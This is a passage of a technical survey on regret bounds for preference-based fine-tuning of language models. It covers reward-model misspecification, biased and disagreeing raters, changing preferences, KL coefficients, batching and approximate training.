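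Earlier studies of active queries, which also chose what to ask raters, had similar results. In 2024 Dwaracherla and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs improved a reward model while the language model stayed fixed. According to Asghari and colleagues, studies of active exploration have reported savings of two to five times on narrower sets of prompts.

Fresh data therefore account for most of the gain in the DPO experiments, while the Gemma experiment is good evidence that exploration can add a substantial gain of its own. The information-directed method chooses among 16 responses sampled from the current policy, so it learns faster about likely responses but will rarely find one that the policy gives once in 10,000 draws. Bonuses in the loss are meant to solve the harder problem of finding such rare responses, but none of these experiments isolates that problem.

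Part of the saving comes from better optimisation. Earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Methods without a separate reward model, a family that includes DPO, were not competitive in their tests. The penalty Asghari and colleagues use pulls the policy towards a moving average of its past versions instead of a fixed reference policy, so the logarithmic regret bounds do not apply to their training.

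All these experiments report win rates, average rewards or benchmark scores of trained policies, not cumulative regret. Regret would include drops in response quality during training, which a final score does not measure. For example, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, every method that Zhang and colleagues tested got worse in the second iteration. XPO fell slightly further in the third, while the others partly recovered.

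We can roughly estimate the difference in preference regret between SE-POPO and DPO in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, because the unknown win rate of the best policy cancels in the comparison. Both methods collect their first batch of responses from the starting model, and their second and third batches from the policies trained in the first and second iterations. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's versions of those two policies had win rates 0.1 and 1.7 points higher than DPO's. If the three batches were equally large, SE-POPO's average advantage was 0.6 points, or about 60 extra wins per 10,000 responses. By this estimate, exploration did not make the responses worse during data collection.

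## What the bounds assume about models, raters and scale

The regret bounds rest on assumptions about the reward model, the raters, the set of possible responses and the timing of labels. Preference training for language models violates all of them to some degree. Some violations loosen the bounds only by a constant factor, while others add a loss to every round that more data cannot remove.

### Misspecified reward models

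Realizability is unlikely to hold exactly for a neural reward model. The misspecification error is the largest mistake of the best candidate:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\, \max_{x,a}\, |f(x,a) - f^*(x,a)|.$$

For rewards that are approximately linear in $d$ features, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, credit Lattimore and colleagues with a lower bound of order

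$$d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T.$$

With ten features and an error of 0.05, the second term is 0.16 per round and exceeds the first after about 4,000 rounds. After that, learning faster makes little difference.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ means that the loss can be much larger than the error of the best model. Suppose one of a billion responses earns 0.75 and the rest earn 0.2. With 10,000 features, the feature vectors can be so close to perpendicular that, for each response, some linear model predicts 0.75 for it and between 0.15 and 0.25 for all the others. The best model is therefore off by at most 0.05. But the learner can't tell from ordinary responses which untried one is excellent, so it loses 0.55 per round until it happens to try that one, probably after hundreds of millions of rounds.

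Earlier algorithms required $\varepsilon$ as an input, and a learner has no obvious way to estimate it without knowing the true rewards. Foster and colleagues run several copies of a generalised SquareCB, each tuned to a different guess of $\varepsilon$, and use a second bandit algorithm to select which copy acts. Their regret bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It also depends on the root-mean-square error over the contexts that occur, rather than the largest error. A model that is off by 0.5 on 1% of prompts and exact on the rest has a largest error of 0.5 but a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

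Under a KL penalty, the loss is quadratic in the estimation error, so a small misspecification error should do less harm. Hong and colleagues add the error, which they call $\zeta$ and assume to be known, to the bonus of KL-UCB. Their theorem bounds KL-regularised regret by order

$$\eta\, d_{\mathcal{F}} \log(NT/\delta) + \eta\, T \zeta^2.$$

For $\eta = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.005 per round.

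That figure is probably too low. With a misspecified class, least squares can select a model whose total squared distance from the best candidate is of order $T\zeta^2$. By the definition of uncertainty, the model's error on a new pair can be about $u_t\,\zeta\sqrt{T}$. The theorem's weight on $u_t$ in the bonus is of order $\sqrt{\log(NT/\delta)}$, too small to cover such errors. Raising the weight would multiply the second term by the eluder dimension. With ten features, the loss would be at least 0.05 per round, still well below the 0.25 that always following the reference policy could lose.

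The theorem covers only scores, and Hong and colleagues leave comparisons to future work. They also point to studies suggesting that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where the predicted rewards for a few responses are extremely wrong. A single such response makes $\zeta$ large, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

### Raters with a bias

Bradley–Terry theorems assume that every label comes from one fixed reward function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* allows $M$ raters to judge each comparison, each with their own deviations from an ideal rater. If $p_t^*$ is the ideal rater's probability of preferring the learner's response and $p_t^m$ is that of rater $m$, every rater must satisfy

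$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t^m - p_t^*| \le \omega.$$

Regret is the shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, as the ideal rater would judge it. For single-step problems with linear rewards, the paper's algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt{T/M} + d\omega$, and no algorithm can do better than order $\max(\sqrt{T/M}, \omega)$. The table leaves out $d$, constants and logarithms, and assumes 100,000 rounds and four raters. Its last column gives the paper's lower bound for a learner that ignores the bias, capped at the number of rounds:

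| Average deviation per comparison | $\omega$ | $\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$ | Ignoring the bias, $\omega\sqrt{T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 10 | 170 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 points | 100 | 260 | 32,000 |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| 5 points | 5,000 | 5,200 | 100,000 |

The lower bound of order $\omega$ has a simple proof. One of two answers should beat the reference response with probability $1/2 + \omega/T$ and the other with probability $1/2$, but all raters choose at random. The raters deviate from these probabilities only when the learner shows the better answer, so their total deviation is at most $\omega$. Their labels contain no information about which answer is better, however many raters there are, so the learner shows the worse answer half the time on average and loses $\omega/2$ in total.

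For the last column, the paper uses its reduction to a linear bandit with corrupted rewards. Each label is a noisy linear reward plus the rater's deviation. Averaging over $M$ raters reduces the noise but leaves a shared deviation unchanged. An optimistic learner whose confidence set allows only for noise can then exclude the true model and follow a wrong one for a long time. The paper takes the rate $\omega\sqrt{T}$ from the literature on corrupted bandits and does not construct an example of this failure.

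Its algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates were very uncertain at the time. A biased label does the most damage in these comparisons because few other labels can offset it. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) uses a similar weighting against an adversary who flips $C$ labels. The flipped labels add regret of order $dC$, which matches the lower bound.

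For real raters, the main difficulty is that $\omega$ must grow more slowly than $T$. A pool of raters who favour long answers by five percentage points does so in every comparison, so $\omega = 0.05\,T$ and the guarantee is linear in $T$. In the example, extra raters stop helping much once the average deviation exceeds about 0.16 points. The theory therefore supports spending on better instructions or more expert raters before paying for more votes from the same pool.

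### Disagreement and cycles

Sometimes no ideal rater exists, because people want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief answer with probability 95%, and the other 40% prefer it with probability 5%. Overall, the brief answer wins 59% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36 in a Bradley–Terry model. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always answers briefly. It has zero regret, yet it gives 40% of users the answer they nearly always reject. If the prompt or the user's history showed which group the user belonged to, the learner could include that in the context.

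A group of raters can also have cyclic preferences. If a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 67%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can represent the majority's choices only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that with three or more raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next response with probability proportional to a fixed utility. In a very large population of such raters, however, pairwise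 win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The cycles arise from majority votes in small panels, so the theorem is a reason to distrust such votes but gives little information about the population. Cycles that persist as the panel grows require groups of raters with different criteria, as in the example above. The bounds for general preference models cover both cases because they assume no underlying reward.

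### Changing tastes

*ANACONDA* (2022) points out that the best fixed action is too low a standard for the learner if tastes change. Suppose users prefer style A in the first half of a run and style B in the second. A learner that always shows A does as well as any fixed choice, but for half of the run users see the style they like less. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner's choice in each round with the best action for that round.

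*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves bounds for $K$ actions without contexts. They are of order $\sqrt{SKT}$ for $S$ abrupt changes and $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for gradual drift, where $V$ measures the total change in win probabilities. With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, ten abrupt changes raise the bound from 1,000 to about 3,200, and a total drift of 1 raises it to 4,600. If preferences keep drifting at that speed, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound stays at about 0.046 per round however large $T$ becomes.

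Even these rates need some structure in the preferences. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) shows that if we assume only that one action beats all the others in every round, there is a family of problems on which no algorithm achieves sublinear dynamic regret, even though none of the changes is significant by the paper's definition.

Conversations add another difficulty because the responses a user sees affect what the user asks next. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) study tasks with $H$ steps and adversarially changing preferences, and base the loss on each action's average chance of beating the others. The best possible regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Because the shown pair influences the next step, this regret is multiplied by $H^{1/3}$, or about 2.2 for ten steps.

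All these measures compare the learner with the best policy under the modelled preferences. Low regret means that the learner satisfied those preferences, whether or not they are worth satisfying. If raters prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the learner with the lowest regret gives confident answers, even when those answers are wrong.

### The number of possible responses

Bounds with a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ are vacuous for language models, because $K$ is the number of possible responses and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ responses of length $L$. The factor disappears if something else limits how much the learner has to learn.

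One possibility is a small number of features. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model describes each token with 4,096 numbers, and a common design computes the reward as a linear function of the numbers for the last token. Another is the logarithm of the number of models, together with the coverage that a KL penalty provides, as in greedy sampling. For this case, the table assumes 16 bits per trained weight, $\eta = 1$ and Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1:

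| What limits the learning problem | Size | Comparisons before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Features, compressed | $d = 512$ | 260,000 |
| Features, full | $d = 4{,}096$ | 17 million |
| Last layer, greedy sampling | $\ln N = 45{,}000$ | 12 billion |
| All 8 billion weights, greedy sampling | $\ln N = 9 \times 10^{10}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |

The first two rows use $d\sqrt{T}$ without constants or logarithms, and the other two include the constants from the proof. Meta had about 2.9 million comparisons for Llama 2, which is enough only for the first row. Compressing the features usually makes the reward model fit less well, and the resulting misspecification error adds a loss to every round.

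Splitting a response into parts would also help. If each token in each position counted as an item in Qin and Zhang's item-set bound, 100-token responses over a vocabulary of 50,000 would involve only 5 million items. But the bound requires a separate reward for each item, while a rater judges the whole response, and a word's value depends on the words around it.

### Practical values of η

Published training recipes usually include the KL coefficient, which is $1/\eta$. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02 for InstructGPT in 2022 ($\eta = 50$), Meta used 0.01 or 0.005 for Llama 2 ($\eta = 100$ or $200$), and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default in the original DPO experiments ($\eta = 10$).

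These values mean little without the range of the rewards, $B$, since what matters is the product $\eta B$. Recipes differ in their units. Meta, for example, rescaled the rewards to a standard spread before applying the penalty. The next table shows the factor $e^{2\eta B}$ from the Wang and colleagues bound for greedy sampling:

| KL coefficient | $\eta$ | Reward range 1 | Reward range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
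| 0.5 | 2 | 55 | $5 \times 10^8$ |
| 0.1 | 10 | $5 \times 10^8$ | $10^{43}$ |
| 0.02 | 50 | $10^{43}$ | $10^{217}$ |
| 0.01 | 100 | $10^{87}$ | $10^{434}$ |

The measured KL divergence provides a check that avoids the question of units. A Gibbs policy changes no response's probability by a factor of more than $e^{\eta B}$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\eta B$. If the trained policy is close to a Gibbs policy, the divergences above 25 that Xiong and colleagues reported imply that $\eta B$ is above 25 and the factor exceeds $5 \times 10^{21}$. Greedy sampling may still work well in such a run, but the theorem is not a reason to expect it.

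The bounds for optimistic learners degrade much less when the penalty is weak. Up to logarithms, they are the smaller of $\eta d_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}T}$. With an eluder dimension of 200, 100,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the two are equal at $\eta \approx 22$. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 ($\eta = 10$) is therefore in the logarithmic regime, and one of 0.02 ($\eta = 50$) is in the $\sqrt{T}$ regime.

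### Batches and delays

In most theorems the learner can refit after every label, but in practice labels arrive in batches. If prompts are random, batching adds little regret. The proof for greedy sampling bounds the loss of a policy fitted to $n$ comparisons by $C/n$ for some constant $C$, whichever earlier policies collected them. If the learner refits after every $B$ comparisons, each batch adds at most $CB/n$. With $n = B, 2B, 3B, \dots$ these terms sum to about $C\ln(T/B)$, no more than with refitting after every label. The main added loss comes from the first batch, which comes from the reference policy and loses at most $\eta/8$ per round, or 3,200 in total for 25,600 comparisons with $\eta = 1$.

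Other algorithms need even fewer updates. For linear rewards and random contexts, *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) lists several methods that achieve optimal regret using on the order of $\log\log T$ updates. With base-2 logarithms, $\log\log T$ is about four for 100,000 rounds.

Delays add more regret when an adversary controls them. In Oh's setting, random delays with a mean of 32 rounds add regret of order $32d$, or 320 for ten features. If an adversary distributes the same total delay over 100,000 rounds, the added term is about 18,000, compared with 3,200 for $d\sqrt{T}$. For general function classes and arbitrary contexts, *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves an upper bound of order $\sqrt{\tau\Lambda\log N}$ on the added term, where $\tau$ is the longest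 delay and $\Lambda$ is the total delay. The lower bound lacks the factor $\sqrt{\tau}$, which is 8 when the longest delay is 64 rounds.

These results explain why training in large batches can work, but not why fresh data helped so much in the language model experiments.

### Approximate training

The KL theorems also assume that the learner can sample exactly from the Gibbs policy for its estimated rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, it could do so by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability $e^{\eta(\hat f - 1)}$. This takes up to $e^\eta$ draws per accepted response on average, which is about 2.7 for $\eta = 1$ and 22,000 for $\eta = 10$. Developers instead train a network by gradient steps, and the result only approximates the Gibbs policy.

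A small error in the policy can cause a large loss, because the KL divergence heavily penalises responses that are very unlikely under the reference policy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that a policy can differ from the optimum by a tiny total probability and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. Language models give every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can be large. If a policy matches the optimum except that 1% of the time it gives a response with reference probability $e^{-100}$, its KL-regularised regret at $\eta = 1$ is about 0.9 per round, far more than the reference policy's regret could be. Analyses often rule this out by assuming bounded probability ratios.

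If training stops 0.001 short of the best penalised value in every round, this adds about 100 to the regret over 100,000 rounds. Regret stays logarithmic only if the optimisation error shrinks roughly as fast as $1/t$.

*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) identifies an advantage of gradual updates. The learner observes scores and uses neither a KL penalty nor an exploration bonus. After each round, it multiplies the probability of every action by $\exp(\alpha \hat f_t)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Under realizability and with random contexts, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, up to logarithmic factors.

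The small step size $\alpha$ provides the exploration. For ten actions, a million models and 100,000 rounds, it is about 0.0009, so an action that looks worse by 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds to lose half its probability relative to the best one. In that time, the learner collects enough data to detect a wrong prediction. A bad action can stay fairly likely for long only if the predictions are repeatedly wrong about it, and the regression guarantee limits the total of such errors. A variant with batches that double in length needs only about 17 updates. The bound still contains $\sqrt{K}$ and the theorem assumes exact updates, but it suggests that the slow pace of policy training may itself help exploration.

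### What worst-case bounds are good for

A regret bound must hold for every problem that meets its assumptions, including ones with a single excellent response among a billion ordinary ones. Typical prompts are probably much easier, because many responses are good and similar responses tend to have similar rewards. A bound too loose to guarantee anything useful is therefore not evidence that a method will fail.

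A bound can also help developers choose between designs when its constants are useless. The factor $\kappa$ suggests choosing opponents of similar quality, and the experiments of Chen and colleagues support that choice. The analysis of biased raters gives developers a reason to reweight labels, even if they will never know $\omega$.

Rankings based on upper bounds alone can be wrong. The greedy-sampling argument gives its smallest exponential factor when both responses come from the reference policy, so ranking sampling methods by that factor would favour stale data, contrary to the experiments. A ranking is more reliable when a lower bound supports it. For example, Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail under a weak penalty, and no improvement in the analysis can remove that failure.
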